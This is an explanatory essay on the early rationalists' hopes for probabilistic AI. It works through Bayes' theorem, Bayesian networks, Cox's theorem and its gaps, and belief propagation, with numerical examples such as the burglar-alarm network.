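# Early rationalist hopes for probabilistic AI and the decline of Bayesian graphical models

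## What logical, neural and probabilistic AI were, and who the rationalists were

Probabilistic AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a program stores knowledge as probabilities and draws conclusions using probability theory. Between 2006 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and others around the blog Overcoming Bias thought it was the best available guide to what intelligence is. The public at the time saw the field as having only two approaches, logical AI and connectionism. Logical AI represents knowledge as symbolic statements and uses rules to derive new ones. Connectionism builds networks of simple units and learns the strengths of their connections from examples. After 2012, connectionism, under the name deep learning, overtook the other approaches.

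Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019), the blog's general theme was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky came to that theme from AI, having founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Singularity University had just acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their brands.

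Yudkowsky's blogging grew out of his AI work. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem on an earlier mailing list. He then worked directly on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. In February 2009 his posts were used to start a new community blog, LessWrong (the EA Forum puts the founding in early March). The collected series became known as the Sequences, and the people who gathered around the two blogs became known as the rationalists.

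### Logical AI

Suppose a garage wants a program to find out why a car will not start. A builder of logical AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), would question a mechanic and write down the answers as rules. One rule might be that if the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat. Another might be that if the battery is flat and less than a year old, the alternator is faulty. A user then enters the facts, say a silent starter, dim headlights and a battery six months old. The program searches for a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, finds the first rule, and adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. The second rule now applies, so the program adds "the alternator is faulty". It stops when no rule yields anything new.

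If the facts and the rules are true, the conclusion is true, and a mechanic can read every step that led to it. But the rules are not quite true. Dirt can dim the headlights while a loose wire stops the starter from working. The programmer can add that exception, but it will have exceptions too, and there is no natural place to stop. Simple rules like these also can't express that dim headlights are weaker evidence than a silent starter. Marvin Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, blamed his colleagues' "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability" for systems too rigid to cope with exceptions. He also thought such systems were inherently bad at problems where many weak influences act at once, such as recognising patterns.

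### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network is made of units instead of rules of this sort. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into an output. In the simplest version, the output is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.

The standard "exclusive or" task requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit cannot do this, whatever its weights. Either input alone must push the sum above the threshold, so each weight must be larger than the threshold. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so the threshold cannot be negative. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, and the unit switches on when both inputs are 1, although it should stay off. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of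 1957, an early learning network, had this limit, and Minsky and Seymour Papert made it famous in 1969.

A hidden layer of units between input and output removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can switch on when at least one input is 1, and another only when both are. An output unit that subtracts the second from the first then gives the right answer in all four cases. The hidden units must respond non-linearly, as a threshold does, because layers that only compute weighted sums can be replaced by a single such layer.

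A person can find those weights by hand for exclusive or, but not for recognising a face, and until the 1970s researchers had no good way to train the hidden layers. Backpropagation trains them. It needs units whose output varies smoothly, so an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, replaces the hard threshold. The smallest possible chain has one input, one hidden sigmoid unit and one output. If the input is 1 and the first weight is 0, the hidden unit receives 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The output is the second weight times this hidden value, so a second weight of 2 gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the right answer was 0 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is 0.5.

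Calculus now gives the effect on the error of a small change anywhere in the chain, starting at the output and working back:

- At the output itself, the error changes at a rate of 1.
- The output changes with the second weight at a rate of 0.5, which is the hidden value. The error's slope for that weight is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The output changes with the hidden value at a rate of 2, and the hidden value changes with the first weight at a rate of 0.25, the steepness of the sigmoid at 0. The slope for the first weight is 1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

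Shifting each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope, to −0.05 and 1.95, lowers the output from 1 to about 0.95. Training repeats this step over many examples. Working backwards saves computation because the calculation for earlier layers reuses the slopes from later ones, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network.

In 1990 Minsky saw considerable promise in such networks for pattern recognition. He judged them far weaker at goal-directed reasoning, parsing and analyzing causes, which were the strengths of symbolic programs. A trained network also contains nothing the mechanic could read.

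### Bayes' theorem

The car rules failed because evidence usually makes a conclusion more or less likely without settling it. Bayes' theorem fixes how much more or less. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) reads "the probability of H given E". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability once the evidence counts.

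Yudkowsky's primer, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, works out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her mammogram is positive. In its example, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer: 0.8 × 0.01 divided by (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99).

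In the studies Yudkowsky cites, most doctors put the figure between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right. They mistake the test's hit rate for the answer and ignore the prior, which matters a great deal. If one woman in ten had cancer to begin with, the same positive result would mean a 48% chance of cancer.

### Bayesian networks

Reasoning about one hypothesis and one test takes three numbers, but a program that reasons about many things at once needs far more. David Kinney, in *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, describes how easily people revise their beliefs, as when someone sees a cloudy sky and immediately thinks rain more likely. To do the same by the rules of probability, a program needs the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of the variables. With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n combinations. A university lecture,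 *Representing Knowledge with Bayesian Networks* (2011), calls a table of these probabilities essentially impossible beyond about ten variables.

Bayesian networks are a way around the table. Judea Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia article that he wrote in 1997, dates them to the late 1970s and to models of reading, in which expectations about meaning and the evidence of the eyes have to combine into one interpretation. They rest on the idea of conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when

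P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z)

or, put differently, when anyone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y.

The usual illustration is Pearl's, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig retell it in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of their AI textbook. A house has a burglar alarm. A burglary will probably set it off, and a minor earthquake may too. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to telephone the owner at work if they hear the alarm. John sometimes mistakes the telephone for the alarm, and Mary plays loud music and sometimes misses it. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and a variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probabilities below come from Hauskrecht's lecture notes on the same example.

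| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.001 | 1 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.002 | 1 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 0.95 with both; 0.94 with a burglary only; 0.29 with an earthquake only; 0.001 with neither | 4 |
| John calls | Alarm | 0.90 if it rings; 0.05 if not | 2 |
| Mary calls | Alarm | 0.70 if it rings; 0.01 if not | 2 |

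John's and Mary's calls are not independent. On these figures, John has about a 5% chance of calling, but about an 18% chance if Mary has called, since her call is a sign that the alarm is ringing. If we already know the alarm is ringing, John's chance is 90% whether or not Mary has called. Their calls are therefore conditionally independent given the alarm, and the graph shows this by having no arrow between them.

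The missing arrows are what save the numbers. Any joint distribution is a product in which each variable depends on all those before it. For the alarm that means storing 1 number for the burglary, 2 for the earthquake, 4 for the alarm, 8 for John and 16 for Mary, 31 in all, which is as many as the full table requires (2^5 − 1, because the probabilities must sum to 1). Conditional independence allows each variable to drop everything except its parents:

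P(x1, ..., xn) = product over i of P(xi | parents of xi)

and the count falls to 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10. Nothing is lost, provided that the independence assumptions are right. The probability that the alarm rings and both neighbours call, with no burglary and no earthquake, is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.00063, and the same multiplication gives every other entry of the full table.

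A program can therefore answer any question about the five variables, such as how likely a burglary is if both neighbours call. The entries in which both call add up to 0.00059 with a burglary and 0.00149 without one, so the chance of a burglary is about 28%, up from 0.1% before the calls. Although the arrows run from causes to effects, this calculation reasons from the calls back to the burglary.

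The saving matters more in networks with more than five variables. For 30 variables with five parents each, Russell and Norvig calculate that a Bayesian network needs 960 numbers, while a full joint table needs more than a billion. They also cite a network for internal medicine with 448 variables. Its builders assumed that each disease produces a symptom independently of the others, which reduced the number of values needed from 133,931,430 with full tables for the same graph to 8,254. The saving also depends on how the graph is drawn. If the builder of the alarm network starts from the telephone calls and works back towards the causes, the network needs 13 numbers, and in the worst order it needs all 31. Even in a compact network, exact inference can take exponential time when many paths connect the same variables.

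Unlike the car rules, the tables can account for exceptions without anyone having to list them. John's 10% chance of failing to call covers lunch, holidays and a passing helicopter. The network also keeps some of the virtues of logical AI, because a person can read and dispute each arrow. Pearl wrote that rule-based systems and neural networks model the process of reasoning, whereas a Bayesian network models the environment itself. He thought the greatest strength of Bayesian networks was causal reasoning, and that the strengths of neural networks lay in the "quick adaptation of simple motor-visual functions".

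Despite the name, using a Bayesian network does not commit anyone to Bayesian methods in statistics, as Kevin Murphy notes in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*. The rationalists held a view on what a rational belief is, but an engineer can fill in a network's probability tables by counting cases without holding one.

### Many methods or one standard

Minsky had already written in 1990 that whether to pursue logic or neural networks was "simply a wrong question". He wanted large systems that would use each to make up for the other's faults. He also advised researchers to look to biology rather than physics for guidance, because a brain has thousands of specialised parts and no short list of principles will explain it.

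Yudkowsky also refused to choose between logical and connectionist AI. His post "Logical or Connectionist AI?" appeared on 17 November 2008, and according to a summary relayed by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, it treats the two as just two of many possible designs. But unlike Minsky, who saw no unifying theory to be found, Yudkowsky thought one existed and applied to any mind, whatever its parts. In another post that year, "Beautiful Probability", he held that Bayesians expect probability theory, and rationality itself, to be consistent and even beautiful mathematics, according to LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*.

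One can accept probability theory as the standard for judging beliefs without expecting successful AI to contain explicit probability tables or arrows between named causes, because the standard doesn't specify how to compute beliefs. The later success of neural networks counts heavily against that expectation about how AI would work, but much less clearly against the standard.

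## Jaynes's probability theory as the rationalists' standard for a mind

Yudkowsky took his standard for judging beliefs from E. T. Jaynes, a theoretical physicist who died in 1998 with his main book, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, unfinished. *Honesty in Inference*, a 2004 review of the book in American Scientist, attributes Jaynes's reputation to the principle of maximum entropy. Of the probability distributions that agree with what someone knows, the principle selects the most uncertain one, because any other implies more than the person knows. The book is more broadly about how to reason when there is too little information for deduction.

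Jaynes begins *Probability Theory* (2003) with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest, but he has not deduced it. The man might own the shop and be on his way home from a masquerade party, and a passing truck might have thrown a stone through the window. Jaynes adds that if policemen saw this several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore it. The policeman's conclusion therefore depends on past experience as well as on the evidence at the scene.

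### The robot and its two rules

To find the rules of such reasoning, Jaynes imagined designing a robot. This kept psychology out of the matter. He wanted rules that a rational person would wish to follow, and he did not claim that human beliefs have numerical strengths. He set three requirements:

- The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- Its reasoning agrees with common sense about the direction of change. If news makes A more plausible and does not affect how plausible B is given A, then "A and B" cannot become less plausible.
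- It is consistent. Different routes to a conclusion give the same result, the robot ignores no relevant evidence, and equal states of knowledge lead to equal plausibilities.

Jaynes held that these requirements leave only one possible set of rules. The proof goes back to R. T. Cox, who published it in 1946, and the result is known as Cox's theorem. Jaynes (1995), in the draft of *Probability Theory*, writes A|C for the plausibility of A given C, and AB for "A and B are both true". He first asks what AB|C can depend on. The separate plausibilities A|C and B|C are not enough. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person has a brown right eye, but very implausible that both are true. The robot has to judge B, and then judge A on the assumption that B is true:

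AB|C = F(A|BC, B|C)

for some function F. With three propositions, the robot can combine the first two and then add the third, or start with the last two. Consistency requires the same answer either way:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

A robot that took averages would fail this test, because from 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 it would get 0.4 by one route and 0.55 by the other. Multiplication passes, and Cox showed that if F is smooth and increases with both of its inputs, it must be multiplication, apart from a relabelling of the robot's plausibility scale. On the relabelled scale, certainty is 1 and impossibility can be set at 0.

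A similar argument covers negation. The plausibility of "not A" must depend on that of A, and the only dependence that fits the product rule makes the two add up to 1, after another harmless relabelling. The result is the two basic rules of probability:

p(AB|C) = p(A|BC) × p(B|C)

p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1

"Or" can be built from "and" and "not", so the robot needs no further rules for combining statements. Because AB and BA are the same statement, p(A|BC) × p(B|C) equals p(B|AC) × p(A|C). Dividing both sides by p(B|C) gives Bayes' theorem.

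The robot may store odds or logarithms, as long as they convert into probabilities. The two rules do not supply its starting numbers. Jaynes thought the principles for assigning those numbers, such as maximum entropy, made up half of the theory needed in applications.

### Laws and tools

Jaynes complained that very few computer programs met his requirements. Most used ad hoc procedures, and he argued that any procedure in conflict with the rules of probability must produce inconsistencies when applied outside a narrow area. Yudkowsky, in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, repeated Jaynes's point that Bayesian results are mathematical theorems that follow inevitably. In 2008 he developed the contrast between ad hoc procedures and theorems into a distinction between tools and laws, in which a tool is a procedure that someone can run, such as a statistical test, and a law limits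 what any tool can achieve.

In a passage of "Beautiful Probability" that Quotables (2018) reproduces, Yudkowsky compared Bayesian inference to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of physics. No engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half of its heat into work, and Yudkowsky held that the Bayesian calculation sets the same kind of limit on inference. He argued that if another method does better, it must be using knowledge that the calculation left out, and that the Bayesian answer will be at least as good once that knowledge is included. People who use ad hoc tools, in his view, never know whether someone will soon find a better one.

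Yudkowsky expected sceptics to point to useful ad hoc methods such as regularised linear regression. In its simplest form, this method fits a slope w to data by minimising

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

where the second term penalises steep slopes. It looks like a trick to stop the line from following noise. But suppose the errors in y follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the prior for w is a bell curve around zero with variance τ². The logarithm of the posterior is then a constant minus

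Σ(y − wx)²/2σ² + w²/2τ²

and the most probable slope is exactly the one that the regression picks when λ = σ²/τ². The penalty is a prior in disguise, a belief that steep slopes are unlikely.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim about hidden knowledge, but the guarantee is only that a Bayesian calculation is best on average over the situations its prior describes. With a bad prior, an ad hoc method can beat it. The ad hoc method would then contain useful knowledge, but that is little help to a builder if nobody can say what the knowledge is. The Bayesian calculation may also take too long, as exact inference does in many Bayesian networks.

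### From the robot to every mind

Jaynes described a machine that someone might choose to build. Yudkowsky made a claim about every mind that works, including those whose builders never thought about probability. He argued for it in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, on the site Read the Sequences. The argument depends on mutual information, which measures in bits how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a belief b and a state of the world s,

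I = Σ P(b, s) × log₂ [P(b, s) / (P(b) × P(s))]

Suppose a switch behind a wall is equally likely to be up or down. A lamp on the near side indicates its position, but is wrong one time in ten. An observer believes the lamp. Belief and switch then agree in two ways, each with probability 0.45, and disagree in two ways, each with probability 0.05. If they were unrelated, each of the four cases would have probability 0.25. So

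I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. An observer who ignores the lamp and guesses has 0 bits and is right half the time.

Yudkowsky's example is a mind that starts with no mutual information with some part of its environment and later has 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. He argues that, unless it broke the Second Law of Thermodynamics, the mind must have encountered evidence in between and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires. The Second Law applies because knowledge can be used to extract work from heat. If a box holds a single gas molecule, anyone who knows which half it is in can place a piston on the empty side and let the molecule push it, which turns heat into work. If gaining that knowledge required no energy, the engine could run forever on heat from its surroundings.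 Yudkowsky concludes that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian".

The core of this argument holds even without the thermodynamics, because a belief that is statistically independent of the facts can be right only by chance. But mutual information alone doesn't make beliefs true. An observer who always believes the opposite of what the lamp indicates also has 0.53 bits and is wrong nine times out of ten. To use the lamp correctly, the observer needs to know that it is usually right, and that knowledge must have a source, though not necessarily the observer's own reasoning. A newborn animal can have accurate expectations because natural selection removed animals whose expectations were less accurate. If selection counts as a kind of inference, the argument is no longer evidence that the animal's brain makes inferences of that kind.

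### A neural unit that computes a posterior

Yudkowsky's example of hidden Bayesian structure was the meaning of words. He thought philosophers had debated meaning for centuries without noticing that it was a disguised form of inference. A neural unit is an easier case to check because the algebra is short.

Take the flat battery again, but with probabilities in place of the mechanic's rules. A naive Bayes classifier is a program that assumes the symptoms are conditionally independent given the state of the battery. Each symptom then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the battery is flat divided by its probability if not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

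log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(xᵢ | flat) / P(xᵢ | not flat)]

where xᵢ is 1 if symptom i is present and 0 if it is absent. With logarithms to base 2, one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Suppose one car in five that will not start has a flat battery. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits.

| Symptom | Probability if flat | Probability if not | Evidence if present | Evidence if absent |
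|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent starter | 0.8 | 0.1 | +3 bits | −2.2 bits |
| Dim headlights | 0.8 | 0.2 | +2 bits | −2 bits |

With both symptoms, the total is −2 + 3 + 2 = 3 bits, which is odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. With a silent starter and bright headlights, the total is −1 bit, which is odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

Each symptom contributes one of two fixed amounts, depending on whether xᵢ is 1 or 0. The whole sum can therefore be written as a constant plus a weight times each xᵢ, which is what a neural unit computes before it applies its output curve. In natural logarithms, the weight for the starter is ln 36, the weight for the headlights is ln 16 and the constant is −ln 72. With both symptoms present the odds are 36 × 16 / 72 = 8, as before. To turn log odds z into a probability, the unit needs

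P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and this is the sigmoid. A single sigmoid unit with these weights thus computes the posterior exactly.

It does so only if the independence assumption holds. If a corroded cable can silence the starter and dim the headlights while the battery is fine, the unit counts one cause as two pieces of evidence and becomes overconfident. Like the single unit, naive Bayes also cannot compute "exclusive or", so it cannot recognise a fault that produces exactly one of two symptoms.

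### The gap in Cox's proof

Cox's theorem is supposed to show that probability is the only consistent standard, but the usual proof has a gap. Its consistency argument compares two ways of combining three plausibilities, and it applies only to triples that occur among the robot's beliefs. Such a triple requires a chain of four events, each contained in the one before. If the robot reasons about finitely many outcomes, most triples never occur, so the argument does not constrain the combining function F for those triples.

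In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, which first appeared in 1999, Halpern (2011) built a case in which this matters. The case has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Within each group, the beliefs follow from relative weights, except for one tiny change, δ, in the last group.

| Weights in the group | What the beliefs require of F |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
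| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14, with the first outcome slightly less plausible given the whole group | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

In the top row, the first outcome has plausibility 3/5 given that one of the first two happens. Given the group, that pair has plausibility 5/11 and the first outcome has 3/11. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives different answers depending on which two values are combined first. Starting with the first two gives 3/11 and then 3/19, while starting with the last two gives 5/19 and then (3 − δ)/19. No chain of events in this small world contains all three values, so the contradiction never arises in the robot's reasoning. Although F is smooth and increasing, and the plausibility of "not A" is 1 minus that of A, no relabelling turns these beliefs into probabilities.

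Several repairs work. Jeff Paris had already proved the theorem in 1994 by assuming that the robot's plausibilities are packed densely enough for almost any triple to occur. This requires infinitely many outcomes, so his version does not cover even a pair of dice. Terenin and Draper also call Jaynes's proof incorrect as written. Their *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) replaces Paris's assumption with the requirement that the theory stay consistent when events repeat, and this version does cover dice. Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* offers two more repairs: adding imaginary coin tosses to the robot's world, or requiring one F for all the worlds it might face. Halpern also corrected himself there, acknowledging that Cox had seen that F must satisfy the equation for all values and had simply assumed that it does. Halpern thought this strong assumption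 made the theorem less compelling.

Requiring one F for all worlds seems reasonable for Yudkowsky's purpose, since a general reasoner can't know in advance which questions it will face. The counterexample is also slight, because δ can be as small as one likes and Halpern conjectured that every exception lies close to some probability function. He did not suggest abandoning probability, and said it had many other justifications. One is Bruno de Finetti's argument from betting. Someone who would pay 60p for a promise of £1 if it rains, and 60p for a promise of £1 if it doesn't, will pay £1.20 for the pair and collect £1 whatever the weather.

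The requirement that every belief be assigned a real number is harder to defend. The repaired theorems exclude a robot that has only finitely many grades of belief, and one that leaves some pairs of propositions unranked by plausibility. Halpern points out that Jaynes himself thought a theory in which some plausibilities can't be compared might be a reasonable alternative.

### Statements about many things at once

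Jaynes called his theory extended logic. David Chapman, who built the AI program Pengi with Phil Agre, objects in *Probability theory does not extend logic* (Meaningness) that it extends only propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional calculus ignores the internal structure of simple statements. It represents "All men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated letters, so it cannot derive the third statement from the first two. Predicate calculus, which is what logicians usually mean by logic, represents that internal structure using "for all" and "there exists", and can express relations between things.

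Chapman's example is the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% probable that Harold is, and Arthur and Harold are almost certainly different individuals. This should weaken the general belief, but probability theory alone cannot express how the general statement relates to the three individuals. Bayesian networks have the same limit. The alarm network describes one house, and the person using it has to know to make a new copy for another house.

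Jaynes answered this kind of complaint in a passage headed "Nitpicking". He wrote that the phrases of predicate calculus are only abbreviations, and that someone who writes in plain English already uses as much of it as the theory needs. Chapman considers this a refusal to understand the problem. I think Jaynes's answer works for a finite world, where "every vertebrate has one father" is shorthand for a long list of statements joined by "and" and "or", each of which can have a probability. But the list soon becomes unmanageable. Ten animals form 100 ordered pairs, and each pair either is or is not father and child, which makes 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. The robot also needs a prior that links the cases, or it can't infer anything about other animals from Edward's parentage.

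Chapman's objection therefore counts much more against probability theory as a complete account of reasoning than against it as a standard for degrees of belief. He reports that no general theory yet combines probability with predicate calculus. He also concedes that rival systems for handling uncertainty have had few or no practical successes, and that in practice Cox was probably right.

### What the law leaves to the builder

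Even if every working mind must be partly Bayesian, knowing this may be of little help in building one. Even the bent metal strip in a thermostat meets the condition, because it has mutual information with the temperature of the room. Yudkowsky anticipated this complaint in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, where he wrote that knowing *that* a form of thought is Bayesian, without knowing *how*, gives only a password, or at best a hint at the form of the answer. The useful work was to trace the probabilities through each kind of thought in detail.

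The Bayesian description shows what the battery unit's weights should be and why a corroded cable will make its output inaccurate. But for any weights, there is a prior and a set of symptom probabilities for which the unit's output is the exact posterior. A badly trained unit is therefore just as "Bayesian" as a good one, but with a false model of cars. The description becomes informative only when someone compares the model with real cars, and most of the information then comes from the comparison.

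The law also doesn't determine which symptoms to record, how many layers to use or how to find the weights. Backpropagation finds weights without anyone writing down a prior.

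## Pearl's networks: how they compute beliefs and represent causes

Jaynes's rules specify what a program should believe, but not how it can compute those beliefs in a reasonable time. Judea Pearl, who joined the University of California, Los Angeles in 1969 after working in industry, spent much of the 1980s on that problem. His 1982 paper contained the first inference algorithm for Bayesian networks, but the algorithm worked only on trees, in which no variable has more than one parent. The next year, he and his student Jin Kim extended it to polytrees, which allow several parents but only one path between any two variables. Adnan Darwiche tells the history of this work in a chapter of *Heuristics, Probability and Causality*, edited by Dechter, Geffner and Halpern (2010). Pearl published his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* in 1988, then turned from computing beliefs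 to representing causes, the subject of *Causality* (2000).

### Belief propagation

The algorithm for trees and polytrees is now called belief propagation. A small network from *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (Yudkowsky, 2012) can show how it works. The network is another version of the burglar alarm example, in which recessions make burglary more common.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
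|---|---|---|
| Recession | none | 1/3 |
| Burglary | Recession | 0.04 in a recession; 0.01 otherwise |
| Earthquake | none | 0.01 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 0.95 with both; 0.9 with a burglary only; 0.8 with an earthquake only; 0.001 with neither |

Suppose the alarm rings. Each variable sends messages to its neighbours in the graph. Each message here is a pair of numbers, one for "true" and one for "false". A message from parent to child carries a prediction based on causes. A message from child to parent carries the probability of the evidence given each value of the parent. A variable can send a message to one neighbour once it has received messages from all its other neighbours.

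1. Recession sends Burglary its own probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. Burglary combines them with its table and gets 0.04 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.02. This is the chance of a burglary before anyone hears the alarm.
2. Earthquake sends Alarm 0.01 and 0.99.
3. Alarm sends Burglary the chance of ringing with and without a burglary, averaged over earthquakes. With a burglary it is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9005. Without one it is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00899.
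4. Burglary multiplies the prediction by the evidence: 0.02 × 0.9005 = 0.01801 for "true" and 0.98 × 0.00899 = 0.00881 for "false". Dividing by their sum, 0.02682, gives a posterior of 67%.
5. Burglary sends Recession the chance of the alarm in each state of the economy. In a recession it is 0.04 × 0.9005 + 0.96 × 0.00899 = 0.04465, and otherwise it is 0.01791. Multiplying by 1/3 and 2/3 and dividing by the sum raises the probability of a recession from 33% to 55%.
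6. Burglary sends Alarm 0.02 and 0.98, and Alarm uses them to compute its message to Earthquake, 0.803 and 0.01898. The probability of an earthquake rises from 1% to 30%.

In step 6 Burglary sends the 2% from step 1 and not the 67% from step 4. The 67% already includes the alarm, and sending it back would count the alarm twice. In general, the posterior for any variable x is proportional to

π(x) × λ(x)

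where π(x) is the prediction from its parents' messages and its own table, and λ(x) is the product of its children's messages. The algorithm needs only two messages per link, one in each direction.

If the radio reports an earthquake, the message in step 2 becomes 1 and 0. Alarm then sends Burglary 0.95 and 0.8, and the probability of a burglary drops from 67% to 2.4% because the earthquake explains the alarm. Yudkowsky used this pattern to show what was wrong with logical AI. A programmer might write three reasonable rules: an alarm implies a burglar, an earthquake implies an alarm, and an earthquake together with an alarm implies no burglar. When an earthquake happens, these rules imply both that there is a burglar and that there isn't. Researchers tried to repair this with "non-monotonic" logics, which can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive, but the network handles the case without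 an extra rule.

### Loops and junction trees

Belief propagation is exact on this network because cutting any link would split it in two. Each message summarises the evidence on the sender's side of the link, so no node receives the same evidence by two routes.

Message passing can give wrong probabilities when a network contains loops. Suppose a power cut has probability 0.1 and always turns off both the lamp and the radio in a room, which are otherwise on. The room is dark and silent when both are off, so the correct probability of that is also 0.1. In message passing, the Lamp and Radio nodes each send the Room node a 0.1 probability of being off. The Room node multiplies these as if they were independent and gets 0.01. This error occurs because the messages don't include the fact that both depend on the same power cut.

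Pearl's first solution was to consider each case separately. Within each case, the lamp and the radio are independent, so message passing works. The probability that the room is dark and silent is 1 with a power cut and 0 without one. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. But a network with many loops may require fixing many variables, and each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of cases. Darwiche reports that the method proved impractical for such networks.

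The junction tree algorithm, which Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988, groups variables into clusters that form a tree and passes messages between the clusters. Every variable must share some cluster with all its parents. If a variable belongs to two clusters, it must also belong to every cluster on the path between them. For the dark room, one cluster contains the power cut, lamp and radio, and the other contains the lamp, radio and room. The message from the first to the second is a table of joint probabilities for the lamp and radio: 0.1 for both off, 0.9 for both on, and 0 for either one on with the other off. Using this table, the algorithm computes the correct answer, 0.1, in the second cluster.

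Large clusters are a problem because a table for k true-or-false variables has 2^k entries. A network's treewidth measures how large the clusters have to be. If the treewidth is w, even the best junction tree has a cluster of w + 1 variables. The time and memory needed grow exponentially with w.

This quickly becomes a problem for a grid of black or white pixels in which each pixel depends directly on its neighbours. An n-by-n grid has treewidth n, so the computation grows roughly as 2^n. The largest table has about 2,000 entries for a 10-by-10 grid, about 2 billion for 30-by-30, and about 10^30 for 100-by-100, which is still a very small picture.

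### Why no general method is fast

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems for which nobody has found one.

A program that could compute probabilities in any such network could also solve a problem in logic. Given a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not", the problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for its letters makes it true. The formula can be turned into a network by making each letter a fair coin toss and adding a variable for each "and", "or" and "not" whose value follows from its parents. The probability that the last variable is true is the fraction of choices that satisfy the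 formula, so some choice satisfies it if that probability is above zero.

Approximation is easier in one respect, because a program can simulate a network from causes to effects many times and count how often something happens. But when there is evidence, the program has to throw away every simulation that doesn't match it. In the recession network, the alarm rings in only about one simulation in 37, so if the evidence is that the alarm rang, the program can't use the rest. With many observations, it may have to throw away almost every simulation.

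Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this difficulty is also fundamental, because even estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Estimates this rough are enough to solve the logic problem. The program takes as evidence that the formula is true and estimates the probability that its first letter is true. An estimate of 0.5 or more means that the real probability isn't zero, so "true" is a possible value. A lower estimate means that "false" is possible. The program gives the letter that value and does the same for the next one. If any choice of values satisfies the formula, the program will have found one by the last letter.

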